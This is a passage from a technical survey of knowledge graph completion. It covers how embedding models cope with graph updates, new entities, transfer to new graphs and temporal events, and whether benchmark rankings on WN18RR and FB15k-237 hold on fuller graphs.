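Even when a high degree reflects real biology, it may not help in choosing a drug target. UBC has many links partly because ubiquitin is involved in many processes in the cell. Bonner and colleagues consider it a poor drug target for the same reason, since interfering with it would probably have many unwanted effects. A simple precaution is to compare a candidate's rank for one disease with its usual rank across all diseases. UBC ranks 60th for breast cancer, but it is also in the top 100 for every other disease. A gene with few links that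 ranks 60th for one disease and far lower for the rest would be a more interesting lead.

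## What happens when the graph changes after training?

A gene with few links today may have hundreds in five years, but the vectors of a model trained today will still reflect the old graph. In the small graph about bupropion, four kinds of change could put a trained model out of date:

- New fact: a curator adds (bupropion, treats, nicotine dependence).
- Withdrawn fact: a curator deletes (CHRNA3, associated with, nicotine dependence) because later studies contradict it.
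- New entity: a company develops a drug that did not exist during training.
- New graph: a user wants to apply the model to films, with entirely different entities and relations.

A model can learn a new fact through further training. Removing a withdrawn fact is harder, because deleting a triple doesn't undo its past effect on the vectors. A plain embedding model has no vector for an entity added after training, and on a new graph it has no vectors for the relations either.

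### Two versions of PrimeKG

Most experiments on updating models cut a fixed graph such as FB15k-237 into pieces and train a model on one piece after another, so no fact ever disappears. In *PrimeKG-CL*, Radwan, Li and colleagues (2026) instead compared two real versions of PrimeKG: the original release of June 2021, with 8,100,498 edges, and a version they rebuilt from the source databases as of July 2023, with 13,041,729 edges. The 2021 count is twice the 4,050,249 triples given earlier because the files list each link in both directions. The 2023 version has 5,830,243 new edges and lacks 889,012 (11%) of the edges in the 2021 version.

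Not all of that is a change in medical knowledge. Radwan and colleagues queried nine databases again but reused the 2021 data from seven others because of licences or changed interfaces. The seven include DrugBank, DrugCentral and SIDER, which supply drug targets, drug uses and side effects. The benchmark therefore can't show how well a model performs on newly approved treatments. Testing that would require time-ordered drug data.

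Some of the removals may also come from the rebuild. The 2023 version has 25 relation types instead of 30, and the missing five cover interactions of drugs with proteins and with other drugs. They were dropped because their source vocabulary went out of use, although the interactions themselves had not changed. Similarly, if a disease catalogue merges two entries, the same fact can reappear under another identifier, and the comparison counts one removal and one addition. Company mergers and new medical codes can have the same effect in other graphs.

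### Elastic weight consolidation and replay

Radwan and colleagues trained each model first on the 2021 graph, then on nine batches of added edges, grouped by entity type. Training on a new batch changes the vectors, which can make previously correct predictions wrong. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have two standard remedies for it.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes it costly to change the numbers on which old facts depend. After training on the old graph, it gives each number θ in the vectors an importance F, based on how strongly the probabilities of the old facts respond to a small change in θ. The loss for the next batch is then

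loss on new facts + (λ/2) × Σ F (θ − θ_old)²,

where λ sets the overall strength of the protection. For example, the first coordinate of bupropion's vector is 1. Suppose new facts pull it towards 3, with a loss of (θ − 3)². Without a penalty, it moves all the way to 3. If λF/2 is 3, the total loss is lowest at θ = 1.5, and if λF/2 is 0.1, it is lowest at 2.82. An entity with few triples affects few of the old probabilities, so EWC probably protects rare entities least.

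Replay keeps a small store of old triples and mixes them into each new batch. Radwan and colleagues stored 1,000 triples, about one for every 5,670 in the first training set.

The table gives the MRR after the last batch, averaged over the ten stages. Synaptic Intelligence resembles EWC but estimates importance during training. Distillation penalises predictions that differ from the old model's. MIR replays the stored triples most disturbed by the current update. LKGE combines several techniques for TransE, and CMKL combines EWC and replay with a GNN and DistMult. Joint training uses all ten stages' data at once.

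| Updating strategy | TransE | DistMult | ComplEx | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.011 | 0.084 |
| EWC | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Distillation | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Replay | 0.004 | 0.051 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| MIR | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| LKGE | 0.039 | – | – | – |
| CMKL, graph only | – | 0.071 | – | – |
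| CMKL, with text and molecules | – | 0.062 | – | – |
| Joint training | – | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.164 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy for reducing forgetting. Without one, RotatE scored about 20 times as high as TransE, while the best strategy improved RotatE's score by only 5%. EWC more than doubled ComplEx's score but didn't improve DistMult's. Synaptic Intelligence and distillation almost eliminated forgetting in RotatE, but they cut its score by 37% and 57% because the model can't learn new facts when its vectors can hardly change.

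All the scores are low, and the training budget may be one reason. Each stage sampled 50,000 triples per round for 100 rounds, or 5 million in total, but the first stage had 5.67 million training triples. The models therefore trained on each of those triples less than once on average.

Surprisingly, a DistMult model trained on everything at once scored lower (0.047) than one trained in stages (0.058). Radwan and colleagues suggest that the relations interfere with one another. The averaging also puts joint training at a disadvantage. On facts from 2021 that were still in the graph in 2023, joint training scored 0.213 and staged training only 0.096, but the 2021 graph counts for only a tenth of the average despite supplying more than half of the test triples. This implies that joint training averaged about 0.03 on the nine later batches, against about 0.055 for staged training. If joint training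 had the budget of a single stage, it also made only a tenth as many updates. The table is therefore weak evidence against retraining from scratch, especially as joint training nearly doubled RotatE's score.

The steepest drop was in predictions about diseases. CMKL with text and molecules reached an MRR of about 0.32 on the first batch of disease edges just after training on it, but only about 0.09 after training on the last batch, despite using EWC and replay. Models trained in stages without protection against forgetting lost 0.014 on the same batch, presumably because they had learned less of it.

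The way training data is divided into stages can affect forgetting more than the method used to reduce it. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, Jhajj and Lin (2025) trained TransE on FB15k-237 in stages. When the stages grouped triples by relation, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced forgetting from 12.62% to 6.85%. When they divided the triples at random, forgetting was only 2.81%. A random division gives every stage some examples of most relations, which works like replay.

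### Do models drop withdrawn facts?

An ideal update would keep the facts that are still in the graph and drop those that have been removed. Radwan and colleagues therefore split the test triples from 2021 into 1,443,243 lasting ones and 176,856 removed ones. A high MRR is good on the lasting triples but bad on the removed ones.

| Training | Model | MRR, lasting facts | MRR, removed facts | Ratio |
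|---|---|---|---|---|
| In stages, no protection | DistMult | 0.096 | 0.009 | 11 |
| In stages, EWC | DistMult | 0.095 | 0.012 | 8 |
| Joint | DistMult | 0.213 | 0.097 | 2.2 |
| In stages, EWC | RotatE | 0.106 | 0.078 | 1.4 |
| Joint | RotatE | 0.231 | 0.160 | 1.4 |

Radwan and colleagues' interpretation of DistMult's elevenfold gap as correct forgetting is doubtful, because nothing in this training distinguishes withdrawn facts from lasting ones. Joint training, which used both kinds equally, still had a gap of 2.2, so the removed facts were probably harder to predict from the start. The rest of the gap may arise because later batches keep adjusting the vectors of entities still in use, while entities that have dropped out of the databases get no further training. Facts about the dropped entities would then lose rank whether they were true or false. Scoring lasting facts about entities that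 gained no new edges would test this explanation. If those facts fell as far as the removed ones, the model would be forgetting entities that no longer receive training, rather than false claims.

Many of the "lasting" facts may be in that group only because nobody refreshed the databases they came from. Radwan and colleagues say that they limited this analysis to the databases they had queried again, but the two groups add up to 1,620,099 triples, a fifth of the entire 2021 graph. Unless the split kept the two directions of each link together, many test triples also appeared in reverse in the training data, which helps DistMult most because it ignores direction.

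A high ratio isn't enough. DistMult without protection had the best ratio but less than half of joint training's accuracy on lasting facts. The experiment also lacks a comparison with the obvious alternative, retraining on the 2023 graph alone, because its joint training included the withdrawn facts.

Methods that read the graph when they make a prediction can respond to changes without retraining. If a curator deletes the link between CHRNA3 and nicotine dependence, the rule described earlier, which connects drugs to diseases through genes, immediately stops predicting bupropion as a treatment. An embedding model may keep predicting it until someone retrains the model.

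### New entities that displace old answers

A new entity can make an old prediction wrong even if no old vector moves. In the TransE example, bupropion + *treats* is at (3, 1). Nicotine dependence is at a distance of 1 and ranks first once filtering removes depression. Suppose an update adds schizophrenia, which bupropion does not treat, and training places it among the other psychiatric conditions at (3, 1.5). Its distance is 0.5, so nicotine dependence drops to second and its reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.5.

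*Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Pons, Escolano and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual tests miss this effect because, when they test an updated model on an old question, they rank only the entities that existed when the question first appeared. Pons and colleagues ranked all current entities instead. The table gives the results for a version of FB15k-237 that grows from 2,909 to 14,541 entities in five steps. All the methods use TransE. FastKGE freezes all the old vectors, ETT-CKGE learns which old knowledge to transfer, and incDE trains on new triples in order of their closeness to the old graph.

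| Method | MRR among entities known at the time | MRR among all current entities |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on everything | 0.237 | 0.211 |
| Further training, no protection | 0.163 | 0.143 |
| EWC | 0.228 | 0.185 |
| Replay | 0.169 | 0.148 |
| FastKGE | 0.239 | 0.179 |
| ETT-CKGE | 0.259 | 0.200 |
| incDE | 0.253 | 0.186 |

Three of these methods seem to beat retraining under the usual test, which leaves out new entities, but retraining comes first when all entities are included. FastKGE shows the problem most clearly. Its MRR on questions from the first step stays at exactly 0.332 through all the updates if the test leaves out new entities, but drops to 0.179 if it includes them.

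Part of that loss comes from the longer candidate list rather than forgetting, since finding the right answer among 14,541 candidates is harder than among 2,909. Even retraining lost 11% when the list grew. But FastKGE lost 25% and incDE 26%, so updating in steps seems to leave old and new entities poorly separated. *Matched Excess-Outranker Regularization for Candidate-Set Interference in Continual Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2026) notes that existing methods mainly control changes in the learned vectors, which doesn't address the longer list.

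On a version of the data that mostly gains facts, with few new entities, five updating methods still scored slightly higher than retraining under the corrected test (up to 0.215 against 0.204). The loss from updating instead of retraining therefore depends on how fast the number of entities grows. Wikidata grew from 40 million entities to 90 million between 2018 and 2021.

Pons and colleagues also compared ten embedding models on the fast-growing data, using further training without protection. RotatE had the highest final MRR at 0.295, compared with 0.226 for TransE and 0.112 for ComplEx. ComplEx's score on questions from the first step fell from 0.354 to 0.058. RotatE also scored highest on PrimeKG, but TransE scored lowest there, so RotatE's advantage seems more dependable than the ranking of the other models.

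### Scoring an entity that has no vector

The methods above learn a vector for each new entity through further training. In the inductive setting, a model must score new entities without further training, using only the triples that describe them.

Rules can do this if they contain variables instead of names. Suppose a new drug arrives with a single triple, (new drug, binds, CHRNA3). The gene rule immediately predicts that the drug treats nicotine dependence, with the same confidence of 1/2 as for any other drug. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (Ott, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2024) contrasts this kind of rule with rules like "a person born in Amsterdam is Dutch", which are useless in a graph that doesn't contain Amsterdam.

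GNN models achieve the same by attaching what they learn to relations and not to entities. GraIL cuts out the part of the graph around a candidate pair, labels each node with its distances from the two entities, and computes a score from the labelled subgraph. It needs a new subgraph for every candidate, which is slow. NBFNet starts from the entity in the question and passes a signal outward along the links. In the example, the signal goes from the new drug to CHRNA3 in the first step and to nicotine dependence in the second, and the relations it crosses determine the score. One pass scores all the candidates. If the new drug had no triples at all, neither rules nor signals would have anywhere to start. (A drug in a cold-start test is easier, because it keeps its triples for other relations.)

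Because GraIL is slow, its inventors ranked each correct answer against only 49 other candidates, drawn at random, and most later papers on such models did the same. Random guessing then gives a Hits@10 of 10/50, or 0.2. Most of the 49 wrong candidates are also of the wrong type. If the question is whom John married, a random sample will include cities, currencies and languages, and few people.

Ott and colleagues tested how well entity type alone could predict answers by building a baseline that ignores the entity in the question. It learns, for example, that anything with a capital city is a suitable head for the relation *currency*, because both relations involve countries. The table shows average Hits@10 on four inductive test sets derived from FB15k-237. NodePiece is a GNN-based model that represents an entity mainly by the relations around it, and AnyBURL is the rule learner mentioned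 earlier.

| Method | 50 random candidates | All entities |
|---|---|---|
| Type-only baseline | 0.938 | 0.300 |
| NodePiece | 0.926 | 0.450 |
| AnyBURL | 0.753 | 0.584 |

When the correct answer was ranked against 50 random candidates, the type-only baseline beat all 13 published methods. When it was ranked against all entities, the baseline's performance collapsed, and AnyBURL overtook NodePiece. NBFNet stayed near the top in both tests, so some of the reported progress was real. On inductive test sets cut from WN18RR, the baseline ranked 13th of 14 because word senses don't have such clear types.

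For models too slow to rank every entity, Ott and colleagues provide 50 wrong candidates of a suitable type for each question. AnyBURL again beat NodePiece with these candidates, by 0.068.

### Carrying a model to another graph

A completely new graph also has new relations, so a model can't rely on what it learned about relations such as *binds* or *treats*. *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) introduced ULTRA, which instead learns from how relations connect to each other. Models that transfer between graphs in this way are often called foundation models.

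ULTRA starts by building a second graph whose nodes are relations. It links two relations if they share entities, and distinguishes four ways of sharing: head with head, head with tail, tail with head, and tail with tail. In the small graph, *binds* and *treats* share drugs as heads, *treats* and *associated with* share diseases as tails, and the gene is the tail of *binds* and the head of *associated with*. Relations in a graph of films can connect in the same pattern. A film is *directed by* a director, the director is a *citizen of* a country, and the film was *made in* a country. A model that has learned to predict *treats* from the pattern could therefore also predict *made in*.

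*Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling* (2026) describes how such a model then answers a question without using stored vectors for particular entities or relations. For (bupropion, treats, ?), the model gives *treats* a vector of ones and every other relation a vector of zeros. A GNN spreads this signal through the graph of relations, which gives each relation a new vector that depends on its connection to *treats*. The model then gives bupropion the new vector for *treats* and every other entity a vector of zeros, and a second GNN spreads that signal through the original graph to score the candidates.

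*Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) describes ULTRA, a model pretrained on WN18RR, CoDEx-M and FB15k-237 and tested on 57 graphs, often without any training on the target graph ("zero-shot"). Some of its impressive results depended on the lenient test, which ranks the correct answer against only 50 wrong candidates. On the graph HM 1k, zero-shot ULTRA had a Hits@10 of 0.796 on this test, well above the 0.625 of the best model trained on that graph. When the correct answer was ranked against all entities, ULTRA's Hits@10 was 0.092.

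In *QORH*, Xu (2026) points out that the main inductive test sets are pieces of WN18RR and FB15k-237, on which ULTRA was pretrained. The test graphs are therefore not really new to it. ULTRA has no vectors for storing individual facts, so it probably can't recall many answers, but it can learn how Freebase's relations tend to connect. A good score on another piece of Freebase is therefore weak evidence that ULTRA would work on an unrelated graph, such as a hospital's. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) deals with this by labelling each test graph as either related to the pretraining data or new.

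Pretraining on more graphs doesn't necessarily help. *HYPER* (2025) tested versions of ULTRA on 16 new datasets. The average zero-shot MRR was 0.162 after pretraining on three graphs, 0.078 after four and 0.040 after fifty. These datasets contain facts that can link more than two entities, which ULTRA was not designed to handle, so the decline might not occur on ordinary graphs.

Recent successors mostly change how the model describes relations. Xu objects that recording only links between pairs of relations loses information. Such a record can show that *r₁* leads to *r₂* and that *r₂* leads to *r₃*, but not whether any path contains all three in a row. QORH therefore treats each complete path rule as one unit. It also avoids pretraining on graphs that overlap with the tests. *Graphlets as Building Blocks for Structural Vocabulary in Knowledge Graph Foundation Models* (2026) uses small recurring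 subgraphs for a similar purpose. *To Learn is to Wander* (2026) learns from random walks and compares its model with ULTRA and two successors, TRIX and Flock, on 54 graphs.

### Events that repeat

In some graphs, every fact has a date. ICEWS and GDELT record political events from the news, such as one government criticising another, while the dated versions of YAGO and Wikidata (WIKI) record which facts held in each year. The task is to predict the next date's facts from all earlier facts. Trained models often combine a GNN with a sequence model, but a very simple method can match many of them.

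Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024), in *History Repeats Itself*, predict that whatever happened before will happen again. To score a triple at time t, their baseline adds up

2^(λ(k − t))

over every earlier time k at which the triple held, and divides by the same sum over all earlier times. The setting λ determines how fast old occurrences lose weight. For example, Bayern Munich won the German football league in 2001, 2003, 2005, 2006 and 2008, and Wolfsburg won it in 2009. For 2010, with λ = 0, only the number of wins counts and Bayern leads by 5 to 1. With λ = 1, the sums are 0.35 for Bayern and 0.5 for Wolfsburg, because the latest win outweighs all earlier ones together. A low λ suits league titles, and a high one suits the club a player belongs to, which is usually the same as last year. The baseline chooses λ for each relation on validation data. To break ties and score triples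 that have never occurred, it adds a small term for how common an answer is with that relation.

The table compares this baseline's MRR with the best MRR among 11 trained methods in the same study. The last two columns come from *CountTRuCoLa* (Gastinger, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2025). CognTKE is a neural model that follows paths of up to four steps. CountTRuCoLa learns rules with at most one condition, and a rule's confidence depends on how recently and how often its condition held.

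| Graph | Test facts that had occurred before | Repetition baseline | Best of 11 trained methods | CognTKE | CountTRuCoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | 64.9% | 0.245 | 0.217 | out of memory | 0.238 |
| YAGO | 92.7% | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.909 |
| WIKI | 87.0% | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.832 | 0.827 |
| ICEWS14 | 52.4% | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.461 | 0.450 |
| ICEWS18 | 50.4% | 0.287 | 0.337 | 0.352 | 0.328 |

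The baseline beat every trained method on GDELT and YAGO in 2024. YAGO is easy because almost every test fact also held the year before, but trained models still made strange mistakes on it. When one of them, xERTE, predicted an answer that had never occurred instead of an obvious repetition, it nearly always returned the entity in the question, predicting, for example, that John is married to John.

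Trained models have an advantage on the two ICEWS graphs, where about half of the test facts are new. Across the nine graphs in the 2025 study, CognTKE beat the repetition baseline on four, lost on two and ran out of memory on three. So complex models can learn more than repetition, but we can't tell whether a given model has done so without comparing it to the baseline.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TKGB*, tested an even cruder method, which ignores dates and returns the entities that most often occurred with the subject and relation. On average across existing test sets, it reached 81.2% of the Hits@10 of a recent trained model. They then built new test sets from GDELT, including one of events whose answers were not among these frequent entities. On daily financial events of this kind, CognTKE had an MRR of 0.441, compared with 0.031 for the crude method. CognTKE's MRR fell to 0.060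 with monthly data, so its ability to predict unusual events seems to depend on fine-grained dates.

Expired facts were a problem here, as in PrimeKG. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested models on which facts held at a given time and measured how often valid and expired answers appeared in the top ten. On daily political data, a version of ComplEx that uses dates scored 0.634 for valid answers and 0.726 for expired ones. Several other models ranked few expired facts highly, but they also ranked few valid ones highly.

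Their last test used events from 28 August to 27 September 2026, without retraining the models. Given only an entity, a model had to predict both the relation and the other entity. On the earlier test data from the same six datasets, the first 100 guesses had included an average of 33% of the actual events for INFER, a rule-based model, and 29% for G2S, which uses a language model. On the new events, INFER dropped to 19% and G2S to 22%, which put G2S ahead. The models still had access to the events that had happened since training, so up-to-date input alone did not prevent the decline.

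## Do benchmark rankings hold on other graphs?

G2S overtook INFER when the events were new, so the order of two models can change with the data. Most published comparisons use FB15k-237 or WN18RR, but few people need to complete either of those graphs. The scores are a good guide to choosing a model only if the model that scores best on the benchmark also scores best on the graph someone needs to complete.

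### What the test graphs leave out

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) compared ten widely used benchmarks with the larger collections they came from. The first three below are knowledge graphs, and the rest cover academic papers, recommendation and web search.

| Benchmark | What it counts | Share left out |
|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | entities | 63% |
| YAGO3-10 | entities | 95% |
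| FB15k-237 | entities | unknown |
| ogbl-citation2 | citing papers from 2019 | 20% |
| ogbl-collab | pairs of authors | unknown |
| Gowalla | pairs of users and items | 99.1% |
| Amazon-Book | pairs of users and items | 99.97% |
| Yelp2018 | pairs of users and items | unknown |
| TREC 2019 | search topics | 79% |
| TREC 2020 | search topics | 73% |

The shares measure different things, so Amazon-Book isn't necessarily a worse test than WN18RR. The share for FB15k-237 is unknown because nobody distributes the 2013 version of Freebase it was built from any more. The final Freebase release has more than 80 million nodes (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and colleagues, 2023, *Comprehensive Analysis of Freebase and Dataset Creation for Robust Evaluation*), and FB15k-237's 14,541 entities are about 0.02% of that number.

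Five of the ten benchmarks have undocumented restrictions or don't match their descriptions. WN18RR inherited its entities from WN18, whose stated rule was to keep triples if both entities had at least 15 triples. When Li applied this rule to WordNet, only 15% of the entities in either the resulting set or the real one were in both. YAGO3-10 supposedly consists of entities with at least ten different relations, but a rule that requires ten facts fits it much better (97% overlap). A footballer with ten clubs and no other data would have ten facts but only one relation.

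Some benchmarks also use models to choose their questions, for example by keeping only the coding tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models can solve. Li proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score on such a test. Being on the panel lowered a model's score by an average of 4.1 percentage points when the panel had eight models, and by 0.4 when it had 96. CoDEx's hand-checked false triples came from the mistakes of five models, so a new model probably has a similar advantage over those five.

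### How left-out candidates can reverse a comparison

An entity that is missing from the test graph can't appear among the candidate answers. Li calculates when adding the missing candidates would change which of two models is better. Li uses the AUC, which for one test question is the share of wrong candidates that score below the right answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

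If the test graph leaves out a share W of the candidates, the AUC over all of them is a weighted average:

AUC(all) = (1 − W) × AUC(kept) + W × AUC(excluded).

The same holds for D, the lead of one model over another, so

D(all) = D(kept) − W × [D(kept) − D(excluded)].

The leading model loses its lead overall if the lead shrinks by more than D(kept)/W between the kept and the excluded candidates. Li calls this the break-even. (W differs slightly from question to question, which adds a correction of less than one millionth in the example below.)

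On WN18RR, DistMult leads ConvE by 0.0057, but the graph leaves out 63.37% of the candidates for an average question. ConvE is the better model on the full set if it leads by more than 0.0033 on the excluded candidates. DistMult's lead would then be smaller on those candidates by more than the break-even value of 0.0057/0.6337 = 0.0090.

Computing the break-even doesn't require scores for the excluded candidates, but checking whether the real change exceeds it does. When W is above one half, scores on the kept candidates alone can't determine which model ranks higher overall. Even a model with the largest possible lead on the kept candidates, 1, could lose overall, because 0.3663 × 1 − 0.6337 × 1 is negative.

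### ConvE and DistMult on the whole of WordNet

Li could measure the change because WordNet still contains everything that WN18RR left out. The full graph has 112,199 word senses with at least one triple of WN18RR's 11 relations. WN18RR kept 41,105 and excluded 71,094. Li retrained five embedding models on the full graph, with five random seeds each, so that the models could score the excluded senses. Li then tested each retrained model on WN18RR's test questions, first with only the kept senses as candidates and then with both kept and excluded senses. The table gives averages over the seeds, with the AUC for all candidates calculated from the formula above.

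| Model | AUC, kept | AUC, all | MRR, kept | MRR, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.238 | 0.225 |
| ComplEx | 0.918 | 0.919 | 0.486 | 0.476 |
| DistMult | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.458 | 0.446 |
| ConvE | 0.898 | 0.911 | 0.443 | 0.437 |
| RESCAL | 0.876 | 0.865 | 0.469 | 0.462 |

The difference between DistMult and ConvE shifted by 0.0253 in ConvE's favour, almost three times the break-even, so ConvE leads by 0.0104 on the full set of candidates.

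This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models (the sixth model was a baseline that ranks candidates by popularity), and DistMult's original lead is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.0011 to 0.0103, and the lead is clear in only two of the five seeds. Li didn't correct for testing 15 pairs, and a standard correction would widen the interval to include zero. ConvE's lead on the full set is firmer, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0153. The two models may therefore have been nearly tied originally, with ConvE ahead on the full set.

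The reversal also depends on how rare the excluded word senses are. Half of them occur in only one training triple, compared with 8% of the kept ones. When Li reweighted the excluded senses to match the degrees of the kept ones, ConvE's lead disappeared, and DistMult led by a statistically insignificant 0.0034. ConvE may have led before reweighting because it tends to give rare senses low scores whatever the question, which helps here because every right answer is a sense that WN18RR kept. The popularity baseline ranks rare senses low by design, and its AUC was 0.081 higher on the excluded candidates than on the kept ones, a much larger gain than any trained model had.

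Results on the excluded senses themselves support this reading. Li held out some triples that contain at least one excluded sense, and on these DistMult had an MRR of about 0.635 and ConvE about 0.619. More than half of these questions were almost trivial, because the reversed triple was in the training data. On the rest, DistMult scored about 0.15, TransE 0.13 and ConvE about 0.12. ConvE's better AUC is therefore not a good reason to prefer it for filling in facts about rare words.

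The GNN model NBFNet can run on a new graph without retraining, so Li trained it on WN18RR and then gave it the full graph. Its MRR fell from 0.567 to 0.546 when Li added the excluded candidates. That was the largest drop of any model, but NBFNet still had the highest score.

### Why MRR has no break-even

Adding the excluded candidates did not change the order of the five models by MRR, although DistMult's lead over ConvE shrank from 0.0146 to 0.0087. The combined MRR cannot be calculated from the MRRs on the two groups of candidates. The number of wrong candidates ranked above the right answer adds up across the groups, but MRR averages 1/rank over questions, so the effect of the added candidates depends on whether they outrank the right answer on questions the model was getting right or on questions it was already getting wrong.

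Li proves this with a two-question example. In the table, "1 + 0" means that one kept candidate and no excluded candidates rank above the right answer.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | MRR, kept | MRR, excluded | MRR, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 + 0 | 2 + 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 + 0 | 1 + 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Model A scores higher than model B on each of the two groups of candidates but lower when the groups are combined, because both of its correct answers drop to second place while model B keeps one in first. Model C has the same scores as model A on the separate groups, yet it beats model B when they are combined. Scores on the separate groups therefore don't determine which model ranks higher on all the candidates, and the same is true of Hits@k.

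The difficulty does not arise if a benchmark leaves out whole questions rather than candidates, because MRR over all questions is then a weighted average of the MRR on the included and omitted questions. Suppose 60% of a user's questions concern rare diseases that the benchmark omits. A model that leads by 0.05 on the other 40% stays ahead overall unless it trails by more than 0.4 × 0.05/0.6 = 0.033 on the rare diseases. A modest sample of rare-disease questions with known answers could be enough to check whether it does.

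The choice of metric mattered more in this experiment than the missing candidates did. On the kept candidates alone, AUC and MRR order six of the ten pairs of embedding models differently. TransE is first by AUC and last by MRR. Its AUC of 0.970 means the right answer ranks about 1,200th on average among 41,105 candidates, so TransE avoids very poor ranks but seldom puts the right answer first. DistMult's AUC lead of 0.0057 amounts to about 230 places, most of them probably far below anything a user would read.

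### Freebase at full size

FB15k-237 can also be compared with its source, Freebase. In 2023, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and colleagues used the same software to train five models on FB15k-237 and on large graphs made from the whole of Freebase. In 2025, Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues repeated four of the results to argue that rankings on small graphs are misleading. The table adds FB15k-237 results that Gul and Bhat collected from other publications for *When Metrics Disagree* (2026). All figures are MRR, and the next part explains the difference between the last two columns.

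| Model | FB15k-237, same software | FB15k-237, other publications | Freebase, facts split into pairs | Freebase, facts kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.24 | 0.310 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| DistMult | 0.24 | 0.313 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| ComplEx | 0.23 | 0.349 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| RotatE | 0.24 | 0.336 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| TransR | 0.57 | – | 0.66 | 0.64 |

ComplEx ranks last of the four models on FB15k-237 in the first column, but only by 0.01, and it beats TransE and DistMult on Freebase. In the other publications, it has the best FB15k-237 score of the four. With those scores, the order on FB15k-237 matches the order on Freebase except that RotatE and ComplEx swap places. However, the size of RotatE's lead on Freebase can't be predicted from the FB15k-237 results.

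TransR, a relative of TransE that moves entities into a separate space for each relation, changes rank even more. It ranks first by a wide margin on FB15k-237 but last on one version of Freebase. Its FB15k-237 score of 0.57 needs confirmation, though, because the best of the 20 models that Gul and Bhat collected reached only 0.396 on that graph.

The high scores on Freebase also look suspicious. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues describe a test that ranks each correct answer against every entity. But the average rank is only 48 for TransE and 76 for RotatE on the version with split facts. Some questions can't be answered from such a graph, such as which book has a given ISBN when that number appears in no other triple. If one question in a thousand had its answer at rank one million, they alone would raise the average rank to 1,000. The software may therefore have ranked answers against only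 a sample of entities, which would raise every score.

### Facts with more than two parts

Freebase gives each award nomination its own node and links it to the person, award and film involved. FB15k-237 drops such nodes and links the participants directly to each other, so a fact with n participants becomes n(n − 1)/2 triples, or three for a nomination. Nobody can reliably reverse this step, because the three pairs could come from one nomination or from three. Similarly, a graph that records only (drug, treats, disease) loses the fact that a drug works for a disease only when combined with another drug.

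Splitting relations also makes the test easier. If the training data links a person to both an award and a film, a model has a strong hint that the award and the film belong together. If 90% of the triples are randomly assigned to the training set, both links would be there for 81% of the test triples from nominations. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the split relations also resemble Cartesian products.

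All five models had an MRR of about 0.9 on the split relations and 0.58 to 0.76 on ordinary ones. Judging by the overall scores, split relations make up about a quarter of the test questions. When the researchers kept the extra nodes, overall MRR fell by 0.07 to 0.10 for every model except TransR, which lost 0.02. For those four models, ordinary relations account for only 0.03 or 0.04 of the drop, so most of it comes from losing a large group of easy questions. TransE did better on many-sided facts kept whole (0.96) than on those split (0.90), but the whole facts supply too few test questions to affect its overall score.

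### Averages that hide the user's field

An average over all test triples mostly reflects the relations with the most triples. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues therefore also computed MRR for each relation and averaged the results. Scores on the split version were slightly higher under this average, rising from 0.80 to 0.82 for RotatE and from 0.71 to 0.74 for ComplEx, and RotatE stayed first. So the models are not especially weak on relations with few triples.

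Averaging by subject changes the picture more. Music supplies over 60% of Freebase's triples, and RotatE is far ahead there, with an MRR of 0.819 against 0.694 for ComplEx and 0.674 for DistMult. In biology, RotatE scores only 0.560, below DistMult's 0.596 and ComplEx's 0.606. If the 12 largest subjects all count equally, RotatE's lead over ComplEx shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.02. A biologist who chose RotatE for its overall score would have picked the weakest of the three for biology. (TransE's scores by subject are not usable here. Weighted by the number of triples, they average about 0.80, but its reported overall score is 0.67.)

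Accuracy also depends on the direction of the question: ComplEx has an MRR of 0.87 when it predicts tails and 0.56 when it predicts heads. A good overall score could therefore come mainly from finding the diseases that a drug treats, even when the user needs drugs for a disease.

The models did keep their order on one other task. Link prediction assumes that the relation applies to the entity, so Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues also had the models predict which relations an entity should have. RotatE again came first, with an MRR of 0.40, followed by ComplEx, DistMult and TransE, which scored only 0.10.

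### Predicting the winner on an unseen graph

The PROBE experiments showed that the best model can depend on the metric even on a single graph. Gul and Bhat found similar disagreements between metrics in the published results of 20 models on five graphs. Averaged over the graphs, TransE is third by mean rank and sixteenth by MRR, while HolE is seventeenth by mean rank and sixth by MRR. Gul and Bhat tested seven ways of combining metrics into one score and preferred the Z-score, which measures how many standard deviations each result is from the average model. DualE has the best Z-score overall, but the table shows that this guarantees little about its performance on a particular graph.

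| Graph | Model with the highest MRR | DualE's place by MRR | ComplEx's place by MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | ComplEx | 2 | 1 |
| WN18 | DualE | 1 | 4 (tied) |
| FB15k-237 | ConvKB | 2 | 5 |
| WN18RR | HakE | 2 | 8 |
| YAGO3-10 | ComplEx | 16 | 1 |

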